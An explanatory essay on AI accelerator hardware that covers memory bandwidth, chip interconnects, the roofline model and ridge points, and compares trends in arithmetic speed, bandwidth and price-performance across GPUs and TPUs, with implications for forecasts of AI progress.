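# Memory bandwidth, interconnect and the choice of hardware metric that bounds AI capability

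## What an AI chip does and how its performance is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The two main kinds in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Developers train AI models on thousands of these chips at once, then use the chips to run the finished models for users.

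The usual summary of an accelerator is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second, often divided by its price. This leaves out memory and the movement of data. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and because the largest models do not fit on one chip, the chips also have to send each other results. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists three limits on any computation: the speed of arithmetic, the bandwidth for moving data, and the total memory available. Arithmetic speed has improved faster than memory or the links between chips, so it matters which limit applies.

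### One multiplication, followed through the chip

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, which are numbers in large tables called matrices. Text enters the network as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network represents each token as a list of numbers called its activations. Most of the computation is multiplying activations by weights, layer after layer.

*How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, works through an example on the TPU v5e, a small Google chip. The weight matrix has 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, so at one byte per weight it takes up about 67 megabytes.

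The weights start in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. HBM is ordinary DRAM, the main memory of most computers, but manufacturers stack the chips on top of one another and run wires vertically through the silicon. A slab of silicon called an interposer connects the stack to the processor, according to Stanford CS149's *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025). An accelerator has several stacks. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, count eight on Nvidia's newest GPU, the Rubin.

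The weights and activations travel in chunks from HBM to SRAM, a much faster memory on the processor itself. The link from SRAM to the arithmetic units of a TPU has about 22 times the bandwidth of the link from HBM. But SRAM holds megabytes while HBM holds gigabytes, so the weights of a large model can't all stay in SRAM. Moving data farther also takes more energy. Stanford CS149's rough figures are 0.9 picojoules for one 32-bit operation, 5 for a read from SRAM and 640 for a read from the memory of a phone. Those figures assume an old manufacturing process, and HBM is more efficient than phone memory, but they give an idea of why engineers try to use each number several times once it has been read from memory.

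Next the chunks reach the matrix unit, which on the v5e is a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The weights stay in place in the grid while the activations stream across it. Each cell multiplies the incoming activation by its own weight, adds the running sum from the cell above, and passes the total down. GPUs have the same parts under other names and divided into smaller units. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), the matrix unit's counterpart is the Tensor Core, and Nvidia's H100 GPU has 528 of them, one in each of its subdivisions, while a TPU has a few large matrix units.

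The results then go back through SRAM to HBM, ready for the next layer. All these steps overlap, so the next chunk is already on its way while the grid works on the current one. The whole multiplication therefore takes roughly as long as the arithmetic or the data transfer, whichever is slower.

Whether the arithmetic or the transfer is slower depends on how many tokens the chip handles together. At the v5e's peak rates, the arithmetic for a single token takes about 0.34 microseconds and the transfer takes 83, so the grid is idle more than 99% of the time. For a thousand tokens together, the arithmetic takes 341 microseconds and the transfer takes 108, because the chip fetches the weights once and uses them a thousand times. The two times are equal at some number of tokens in between, a crossover that engineers call the ridge point.

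If the matrices are too big for one chip, two chips can share them. Each chip multiplies half of the weights by the matching half of the activations, which gives it a partial sum for every entry of the result. The chips have to send these partial sums across the link between them and add them up before the next layer can start. How To Scale Your Model calls the two-chip case "somewhat contrived", but real systems split their matrices in the same way over many more chips.

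### The numbers on a specification sheet

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed rather than the amount of work. The literature does not always distinguish the two clearly. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the speed, which differ only in the capitalization of the last letter. Multiplying by a weight matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so the matrix above needs about 134 million operations per token. A modern chip performs around a quadrillion operations per second, or one PFLOP/s.

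The number of operations a chip can do per second depends on the number format. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Each halving loses precision, but the number then takes half the space in memory and half the time to move, and many chips can do at least twice as many operations per second on it. A figure in FLOP/s therefore means little without the number format. The table compares the H100, from 2022, with the Rubin, from 2026. The figures come from Nvidia's pages for the two chips and SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

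| Per GPU | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, 16-bit | 0.99 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | 1.98 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s |
| Peak arithmetic, 4-bit | none | 35 PFLOP/s |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions added | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

By these figures, the Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, nine times as fast at 8 bits, and nearly eighteen times as fast when each chip uses its fastest format. Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOP/s for the Rubin, but this is a "sparse" figure, which applies only when many of the numbers in a matrix are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. The table gives "dense" figures, for which the chip does all the calculations.

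All of these are peak figures, the rate a chip could reach in theory. Achieved performance is the rate on real work, and utilization is achieved performance divided by peak performance. How To Scale Your Model reports that even in favourable conditions, the H100 and its successor, the B200, usually reach at most 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, and TPUs closer to 95%. Utilization is lower over whole training runs. It was between 41 and 49% in an older set of runs tabulated by Stanford CS149, which used between 32 and 3,072 GPUs.

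Some of the loss comes from waiting for data, and some from a bad fit between model and chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that does part of its work in blocks 64 numbers wide. Recent TPUs work best on multiples of 256, so they pad the blocks with zeros and multiply those too. Google has an interest in excusing poor scores on its own chips, but the mechanism is real, so utilization depends on both the model and the chip.

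Memory capacity is the number of bytes a chip's HBM can hold. A model with 200 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 400 GB, so it needs at least five H100s, or two Rubins, just to store the weights. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 100 GB and fit on one Rubin.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between HBM and the processor. It can change while peak arithmetic stays the same. At the end of October 2026, Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reported that Nvidia had edited Rubin's specifications. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, reported that memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and the bandwidth of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Peak arithmetic did not change, so tracking the chip by FLOP/s alone would not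 have revealed either reduction.

Interconnect bandwidth is the same measure for the links between chips, and it drops steeply with distance. An H100 can send 450 GB/s to the other seven GPUs in its group over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range link. It reaches GPUs outside the group over an ordinary data-centre network at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. Its HBM is 67 times faster. Each TPU connects directly to four or six neighbours, and data for a distant chip hops from one chip to the next. This layout is cheaper to wire and extends to thousands of chips, but a message may need many hops.

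Latency is the delay before a transfer completes, however small the transfer is. On the TPU v5e, each hop adds about one microsecond, and each link carries 50 GB/s in one direction. A 17-megabyte array takes about 340 microseconds to cross one link, so the extra microsecond hardly matters. A 10-kilobyte message takes only 0.2 microseconds to cross, so latency makes up most of its transfer time and doubling the bandwidth would barely speed it up. Memory also has latency, which Gholami and colleagues note has been even harder for engineers to improve than bandwidth.

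### How models use the chips

Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and a program compares the predictions with the tokens that came next and slightly adjusts all the weights. Because the whole text is available from the start, the chips can process all its tokens in parallel and use each weight they fetch for many tokens. A large run takes weeks and, according to Google Cloud, can involve more than 100,000 chips.

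Inference is the use of a trained model. The weights no longer change, and a job may need from one chip to several dozen. Someone is usually waiting for the answer, so Ma and Patterson stress response time, which hardly matters in training. Inference has two phases, prefill and decode, which use the hardware in very different ways.

In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can process them together, much as in training. This phase determines how long a user waits for the first token of the reply (Gschwind, *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, 2025).

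In decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the chip must finish one before starting the next. Every token takes another pass through the model's layers.

The KV cache stores two kinds of result for earlier tokens, called "keys" and "values", so that the model does not have to recompute them at every step. Prefill creates the cache, and decode rereads it and adds to it with each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of layers in the model, and in a long conversation it can take up a large share of the chip's memory.

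Batch size is the amount of data the chips process together. In training, it is the number of tokens used for each update of the weights, and in inference, the number of user requests served at the same time. With a larger batch, each fetch of the weights serves more tokens, as in the thousand-token example above. This does not apply to the KV cache, because, as imec's *What is your GPU* notes, each user has a separate one. Larger batches also tend to make each user wait longer.

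### Price-performance and the forecast that rests on it

Price-performance is performance per dollar, so it depends on how performance is measured. Google Cloud advises buyers to run a model on each chip, measure the tokens per second, and divide by the chip's cost. In its hypothetical example, a $100 chip runs at 79% of the speed of a $180 chip but delivers 42% more performance per dollar. Long-run comparisons more often use peak FLOP/s per dollar, which anyone can calculate from a specification sheet and a price.

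FLOP/s per dollar has risen smoothly, without discontinuities (jumps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate). Forecasters often infer that the hardware behind AI will not jump either, and that a sudden leap in hardware will therefore not set off a takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level to far greater capability. This inference depends on FLOP/s per dollar being the quantity that limits AI. Memory or the links between chips may set the limit instead, and they may not have improved as smoothly.

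## The roofline: how to tell which hardware limit applies

Engineers use a simple model, the roofline, to work out whether arithmetic or data movement will limit a computation. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced it in 2009 for ordinary processors, and it remains in everyday use. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, for example, draws a roofline chart for programs that run on TPUs and GPUs.

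### Deriving the formula

Suppose a computation needs W floating-point operations and has to move Q bytes between memory and the processor. The arithmetic takes at least W divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s, and the transfer takes at least Q divided by its bandwidth. If the chip does both at once, the job takes the longer of the two times. Dividing W by that time gives the rate:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × W/Q)

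The ratio W/Q, called arithmetic intensity, is the number of operations per byte moved. It depends mainly on the computation, while peak compute rate and bandwidth depend on the chip.

On a chart with arithmetic intensity on the horizontal axis and attainable FLOP/s on the vertical axis, the formula gives a line that slopes upward and then goes flat, hence the name. On the slope, doubling the bandwidth doubles the speed and a higher peak has no effect, while the reverse is true on the flat part. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. The TPU v5e performs 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 820 GB/s from HBM, so its ridge point is 240 FLOP per byte.

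Some computations do too few operations per byte of data to get near a chip's peak speed. To multiply two lists of numbers pairwise and add up the results, a chip uses each number only once. How To Scale Your Model calculates that with 16-bit numbers this comes to half an operation per byte, however long the lists are. In matrix multiplication, the chip can use each number many times, so it can do more operations per byte as the matrices get larger.

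### How large a multiplication has to be

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, work out how large the matrices must be on an H100. The chip peaks at about 2×10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision and has 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its ridge point is about 597 FLOP per byte. They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one "multiply-accumulate", so their figure is half that, about 299.

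Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes M×K×N multiply-accumulates. At one byte per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Dividing the bytes by the multiply-accumulates gives

bytes per multiply-accumulate = 1/M + 1/N + 1/K

The chip's arithmetic and memory are in balance when this sum equals 1/299. If all three sides are equal, each must be about 896. With sides of 448, the intensity is half as high, so the H100 can reach at most half its peak.

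When one side is 1, as in decode for a single user, the chip multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers. The sum is then greater than 1 whatever the other two sides are, so the chip does less than one multiply-accumulate per byte and reaches at most about 0.3% of its peak, or 6.7 trillion FLOP/s out of 2,000 trillion. A larger weight matrix doesn't help, because the number of weights to fetch grows in proportion to the arithmetic.

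In a language model, the short side is usually the number of tokens that the chip processes together, and the other two are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a very large weight matrix, the formula reduces to the rule of thumb that an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. Smaller matrices need more tokens, about 320 for a matrix with sides of 8,192 and about 720 for one with sides of 1,024. For the matrix of 16,384 by 4,096 weights on the TPU v5e, transfer time equals arithmetic time at about 260 tokens.

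This works only if the tokens share the same weights. How To Scale Your Model considers the case where every item in the batch has its own matrix. The intensity then stays at about 2 FLOP per byte, however large the batch is.

On the v5e, switching both the weights and the arithmetic from 16 to 8 bits barely changes the threshold, from 240 to 243 tokens, because the chip's peak arithmetic rate doubles and the bytes it fetches halve. Storing the weights at 8 bits but still calculating at 16 lowers the threshold to about 120, because the chip fetches half as many bytes and its arithmetic is no faster.

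### Links, latency and capacity

The same reasoning applies to the links between chips, which add a second sloping roof. Attainable performance is then the lowest of the peak, the memory limit, and the link bandwidth multiplied by the operations per byte sent over the link.

How To Scale Your Model works through the case of two chips that share one multiplication, using TPU v5e chips at 16 bits, with B tokens and a weight matrix of D rows and F columns. Each chip performs B×D×F operations and sends 2×B×F bytes of partial sums, so the intensity with respect to the link is D/2. At a link speed of 45 GB/s, the ridge point is about 4,380 FLOP per byte, so D has to be more than about 8,755 for compute, rather than the link, to be the limit. B cancels out because a larger batch increases the operations and the partial sums in the same proportion. A larger batch can therefore fix a shortage of memory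 bandwidth but not a shortage of link bandwidth.

To reach its peak speed, a chip generally has to do far more arithmetic per byte sent over its links than per byte moved to or from memory. The TPU v6e, also called Trillium, has a ridge point of about 570 FLOP per byte for its memory at 16 bits. *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, part of the documentation for MaxText, a Google library for training language models, gives a ridge point for the chip's links of 5,100 when traffic runs along one axis of the grid of chips and 2,550 when it can use two.

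Latency sets a minimum on the time a job takes. The delay is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small job than of a large one. Multiplying two 896-by-896 matrices, the size that exactly balances an H100, takes only 0.72 microseconds. If the chip had to wait one microsecond for a message before each such multiplication, with nothing else to do, it would be idle 58% of the time. More bandwidth would not shorten that wait. Splitting the work over more chips increases the idle share, since each chip has less arithmetic to do and the delay stays the same.

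Memory capacity doesn't appear in the formula. It determines whether the weights and other data fit in memory. A job that needs 50 GB fits on both an H100 and its successor, the H200, and the H200's larger capacity of 141 GB does not by itself make the job faster. Extra capacity can still help indirectly, because a chip with more room for KV caches can serve more users at once, and the larger batch raises the arithmetic intensity of the multiplications by shared weights.

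### How the ridge point has moved

The table gives ridge points for four Nvidia GPUs, calculated from dense peak figures. The H100 and H200 specifications come from Nvidia's page for those chips, the Rubin specifications from Nvidia's current page, and the B200 specifications from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, whose bandwidth figure matches Nvidia's. The last column uses NVLink bandwidth in one direction.

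| GPU | Memory bandwidth | Memory ridge point, 16-bit | Memory ridge point, 8-bit | NVLink ridge point, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 299 | 597 | 4,400 |
| H200 | 4.75 TB/s | 211 | 421 | 4,400 |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 281 | 563 | 5,000 |
| Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 208 | 911 | 11,700 |

*Ridge points in FLOP per byte.*

A higher ridge point means that a computation must reuse its data more to reach the chip's full arithmetic speed, not that the chip is worse. The Rubin is faster than the B200 at every intensity, but at 8 bits its advantage ranges from 2.4 times for memory-limited work to 3.9 times for arithmetic-limited work.

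The H200 has the same peak arithmetic throughput as the H100 but about 42% more memory bandwidth, so its ridge point is lower. Memory-bound work can run up to 42% faster on the H200, but a comparison in peak FLOP/s would not show this improvement.

Whether memory has fallen further behind arithmetic depends on the number format. From the H100 to the Rubin, the ridge point rose by about half at 8 bits and fell by about 30% at 16 bits. Nvidia put most of the Rubin's new arithmetic capacity into the smaller formats, so its 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak, compared with twice on the three earlier chips. The Rubin therefore has to process around 210 tokens at a time to reach its peak at 16 bits, but around 460 at 8 bits. The “4-bit” figure is also around 460, because going from 8 to 4 bits doubles the peak and halves the bytes per weight. The smaller formats are probably the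 better guide to current practice, at least for inference, because SemiAnalysis reports that leading open models now come in 4-bit versions.

The ridge point of Google's chips rose even at 16 bits, as Nvidia's did at 8 bits. Between the TPU v5e and the v6e, peak arithmetic grew by a factor of 4.6 while memory bandwidth about doubled, raising the ridge point from 240 to about 570.

A ridge point can also move when arithmetic speed stays the same. The Rubin's 8-bit ridge point was 795 based on Nvidia's preliminary datasheet of June 2026, but the cut in memory bandwidth that Amir reported raised it to 911. Work limited by memory bandwidth will run about 13% slower than the June figures implied, while work well above the ridge point will run at the same speed.

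### Why real performance falls below the roof

The roofline gives an upper bound, and it leaves out several things that slow real programs down.

The roofline assumes that transfers and arithmetic overlap perfectly. If they don't overlap at all, the job takes the sum of the two times instead of the longer one. How To Scale Your Model points out that the sum is at most twice as long. The worst case is at the ridge point, where the two times are equal and a chip without overlap would reach only half its peak. A program may therefore not reach full speed until it is some way past the ridge point.

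The formula for matrix multiplication also assumes that the chip reads each matrix from memory only once. Gholami and colleagues note that this requires local memory large enough to hold both matrices, so the calculated intensity is an upper bound. In practice the chip cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in SRAM and loads some data several times. For square tiles at 16 bits, the intensity is roughly half the tile's side length in elements. If every tile came directly from HBM, an H100 would need tiles about 600 elements on a side to reach its ridge point, even if the full matrices were much larger.

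The error can also go the other way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that some data may still be in the cache from an earlier multiplication, so it doesn't have to be read from memory again. If the matrices are small enough to stay in SRAM, HBM bandwidth stops mattering and SRAM bandwidth sets the slope. On a TPU, where SRAM bandwidth is about 22 times HBM bandwidth, the ridge point drops from 240 to about 11 FLOP per byte.

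Different parts of a chip also have different peaks. A TPU does simple operations on lists of numbers in a separate vector unit, which on the TPU v5p has a ridge point of only about 3. The peak on the specification sheet is for the matrix unit, so it is a poor guide to how fast these operations run.

Slides from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, list eight properties of a machine that affect its speed, including the overhead of coordinating parallel work and the latency of the network. The basic roofline keeps only arithmetic speed and bandwidth. This simplicity makes it useful, but a program can be far below the roof for reasons that don't appear on the chart.

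Large training runs are far below it. Meta reported a utilization of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, reported more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, and puts public benchmarks at 35 to 45%. CoreWeave has an interest in making its own service look better than others, but its numbers are in line with the 41 to 49% that Stanford CS149 tabulated for older runs.

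These percentages usually count only the operations that the model requires. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which Gholami and colleagues say can add about 20% to the arithmetic. With that much recalculation, a run whose chips were working at 50% of their peak would show a utilization of about 42%. Recalculation therefore accounts for part of the gap between reported utilization and the chips' peak.

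HBM bandwidth is unlikely to explain most of the rest. How To Scale Your Model describes a training batch of about 2 million tokens on 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 per GPU. That is more than 50 times what an H100 needs for compute, rather than HBM bandwidth, to be the limit when multiplying by a large weight matrix. Traffic between chips, waiting, and the smaller operations around the matrix multiplications are more plausible causes.

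The margin is smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this lowers arithmetic intensity, because each block of weights, or "expert", processes only part of the batch. If those 16,000 tokens were split evenly among 64 experts, with one expert per token, each expert would get about 256. That is just below the H100's threshold, so memory bandwidth would start to limit training too.

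## How fast arithmetic, memory and links have improved

In 1990 John Ousterhout warned, based on operating-system benchmarks, that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee explained why the problem would get worse and named it the memory wall. Gholami and colleagues restate Wulf and McKee's argument and check it against AI hardware.

### The memory-wall argument

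A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to its arithmetic units. Suppose it finds 80% of the data it needs there and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If it does one operation per clock cycle, it needs something from DRAM every five cycles on average. Once a fetch takes longer than five cycles, the processor has to wait, and faster arithmetic no longer speeds up the program.

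Faster processors are more easily limited by DRAM. If the clock speed doubles and DRAM stays the same, a fetch that took five cycles takes ten. A better cache can compensate by supplying 90% of the data, so that the processor needs DRAM only once every ten cycles. But the next doubling would require 95%, and the one after that 97.5%.

DRAM was also improving, but more slowly than processors. Wulf and McKee concluded, "The difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially." If arithmetic improves by a factor of a each year and memory by a factor of b, their ratio grows by a factor of (a/b)^t in t years. Even a modest difference in yearly rates compounds into a very large gap over a few decades.

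### Three measurements of the gap

Gholami and colleagues measured how fast server hardware has improved, starting with the R10000, a 1990s processor. They chose it because Yann LeCun's group had reported in 1998 how much computing it took to train LeNet-5, an early neural network, on an R10000 system. By their fitted trends, peak FLOP/s grew 3.0× every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6× and interconnect bandwidth 1.4×. Over twenty years, this comes to about 60,000×, 100× and 30×, so peak FLOP/s grew about 600 times as much as DRAM bandwidth and 2,000 times as much as interconnect bandwidth.

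Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a much smaller gap. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, collected the specifications of 47 accelerators released between 2010 and 2023. It estimated that peak arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years (90% range 2.1 to 2.6) and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years (range 3 to 5).

Ma and Patterson compare only Nvidia GPUs, from 2012 to 2022. Arithmetic rose 80× and memory bandwidth 17×.

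The table converts all three results to growth over ten years.

| | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic relative to bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, from 1998 | 243× | 10× | 23× |
| Ma and Patterson, 2012–2022 | 80× | 17× | 4.7× |
| Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | 20× | 5.4× | 3.8× |

All three agree that arithmetic improved faster, but their estimates of how fast the gap grew differ by a factor of six.

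### Why the figures differ

Number format accounts for much of the disagreement. Epoch's trend is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, done outside the Tensor Cores, because too few chips had the newer formats to fit a trend. Ma and Patterson's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters mostly for scientific computing. AI developers have moved to 16 bits and below. Epoch found that the average accelerator supporting these smaller formats has a peak speed about 8 times as high with 16-bit numbers on its Tensor Cores as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 13 times as high with 8-bit integers. For the H100, the gains are about 15 and 30 times. These gains appear in a trend that follows each chip's fastest format but not in a 32-bit trend.

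Smaller formats also let memory deliver more numbers per second, but the gain is smaller than for arithmetic. Going from 32 to 16 bits only doubles that rate, so on the H100 the change widened the gap between arithmetic and memory by a factor of about 7.5 rather than 15.

The measured improvement also depends on the starting date and the choice of chips. The R10000 was a general-purpose processor (CPU), while the later AI chips are specialised accelerators. Gholami and colleagues estimate that today's CPUs have about a tenth of the peak performance of accelerators, so some of their 60,000× increase comes from changing the kind of chip. Epoch AI's hardware database excludes CPUs.

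These two differences are large enough to reconcile the arithmetic trends. Epoch's trend, extended to twenty years, gives about 400×. Multiplying by 15 for the change of format and by 10 for the change from CPUs to accelerators gives about 60,000×. The close match is partly luck, since the two factors overlap and Epoch's data don't go back twenty years. Still, it suggests that the trends differ mainly because they cover different formats and hardware.

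The choice of chips also affects the memory figures. The 17× from Ma and Patterson is well above Epoch's range, which corresponds to 4× to 10× per decade. Ma and Patterson's comparison starts in 2012, a year before HBM appeared, and ends with GPUs that use it. Epoch's set also includes consumer graphics cards, which mostly still use cheaper and slower memory. For the data-centre chips that run large models, 17× is probably the better guide.

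Mixing dense and sparse peak figures can distort a trend further. Nvidia's sparse figure for the Rubin is 43% higher than its dense one, so a series that used dense figures for old chips and sparse figures for new ones would overstate the growth in speed for most programs. Epoch uses dense figures throughout.

Links are the hardest to summarise, and Epoch did not fit a trend to them. The bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its plug-in cards, rose only from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, doubling about every six years. But the H100 also has NVLink, which runs at 900 GB/s. From the PCI Express of 2011 to the NVLink of 2022, bandwidth doubled about every 2.3 years, the same rate as 32-bit arithmetic. NVLink connects only nearby GPUs, however, so this rate does not apply to the slower network between groups of them.

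### Whether the gap has widened since 2023

The H100 was among the newest chips in Epoch's 2023 study, so comparing it with the Rubin shows roughly how chips changed after the study. The table uses the dense specifications given earlier and treats the interval between the two chips as four years.

| H100 (2022) to Rubin (2026) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, 16-bit | 4.0× | 2.0 years |
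| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | 8.8× | 1.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.7× | 1.6 years |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× | 2.2 years |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3.3× | 2.3 years |

Memory bandwidth has grown much faster than the old trend of one doubling in four years. As with the ridge points, the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth has narrowed at 16 bits. At 8 bits it has widened by about half, a little less than the 70% that Epoch's two earlier trends would have produced in the same time. NVLink bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic in both formats.

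These doubling times come from comparing two flagship chips from one company, so the next release could change them a good deal. The comparison does show that the slow growth of memory bandwidth before 2023 was not a fixed limit. Nvidia put more and faster HBM on each GPU once there was enough demand.

Bandwidth per link also leaves out how many chips the links connect. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell GPU that went on sale in 2025, usually comes in racks where NVLink connects 72 GPUs, compared with eight for the H100. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100 but, by that index, about 25 times its capacity for agentic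 inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps.

The GB300's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the H100's, so bandwidth alone cannot explain the 25× either. Part of the gain comes from the larger group: in Epoch's model, a GPU in a 72-GPU rack does about 1.9 times as much work as one with the same silicon in a group of eight. The GB300 also has more than three times the H100's memory and can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which probably account for much of the rest. The 25× is modelled for one kind of work and would be different for short prompts or a small model. But for long agentic tasks, a comparison by FLOP/s would miss most of the improvement.

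### Growth per dollar

The figures so far are per chip. A chip can improve simply because its maker puts more silicon and memory into it and charges more. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), according to Epoch AI, yet the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

In its 2023 study, Epoch found that 32-bit arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9. The number format can change both the trend and the ranking of chips. The best chip per dollar at 32 bits was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, but at 4 bits Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value.

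A newer estimate by Epoch AI reduces this problem by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (range 36 to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years.

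Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The measure also partly reflects who owns the chips, because Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's own accelerators at what the companies pay to have them made, and Nvidia's at a sale price that includes Nvidia's profit. A shift of spending between companies can therefore change the average even if no chip improves.

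The trend in memory per dollar depends on the type of memory. Ma and Patterson report that HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte of capacity and per GB/s of bandwidth, so a dollar bought about 26% less bandwidth. Ordinary DRAM became cheaper. Between 2022 and 2025, the cost of DDR4, a standard type of computer memory, fell to 0.54 times its 2022 level per gigabyte of capacity and 0.45 times per GB/s of bandwidth.

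Memory prices had normally fallen. Ma and Patterson reprint a price list kept by John McCallum, which starts at about $411 billion per gigabyte in 1957 and falls to about $176,000 by January 1987. They attribute HBM's rising price to the difficulty of making it. Manufacturers have to stack more DRAM chips in each unit, and each chip holds more data and is harder to produce. DRAM chips are also improving more slowly. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

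The evidence for the HBM trend is thin. It covers two years, and Ma and Patterson's source is a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the 2025 figure was presumably a forecast. Scarcity may also have raised prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes memory as the bottleneck in chip supply in 2025, when the largest American chip designers used nearly all the HBM that manufacturers could make.

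HBM prices then spiked in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI. Ma and Patterson say the surge affected all kinds of memory and storage, so it also interrupted the fall in ordinary DRAM prices. They expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to diverge again in the long term. That may be right if the cost of stacking is the main cause of the divergence, but a few years of unusual demand make it hard to tell.

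Buyers of AI chips pay for HBM as part of the whole accelerator, so the bandwidth they get per dollar can rise even while HBM gets more expensive. Epoch's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 at its 2025 price. It offers about 3.8 times the arithmetic, adjusted for number format, and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Per dollar, the buyer gets 2.3 times the arithmetic but only about 1.5 times the bandwidth.

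### Growth of the installed stock

The world's total can grow even if chips and prices don't improve at all, because companies buy more chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1× a year. (This has nothing to do with the doubling time of 4.1 years for a single chip.)

To get this total, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch used news about production and deliveries to estimate when buyers switched to the H200, which has more bandwidth. Varying the specifications of chips that come in several versions gave a range of 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5× for yearly growth. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. It counts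 shipments, so it includes chips not yet installed and old ones that may no longer be running.

The five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, with an average memory bandwidth of about 3.5 TB/s, slightly more than an H100's.

Total arithmetic grew more slowly than total bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that arithmetic has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses 3.4×. The number of chips affects both totals equally, so the difference comes from the mix of chips. By these figures, the stock's bandwidth per unit of arithmetic rose about 20% a year, even though the same ratio fell from the H100 to the Rubin at 8 bits.

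The H200 is probably part of the reason, since it added memory bandwidth to the H100 but no arithmetic. Epoch estimates that the H200's share of the two chips' combined shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The effect may not last. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200 but has the same memory bandwidth, and the 2025 total includes no Rubin chips.

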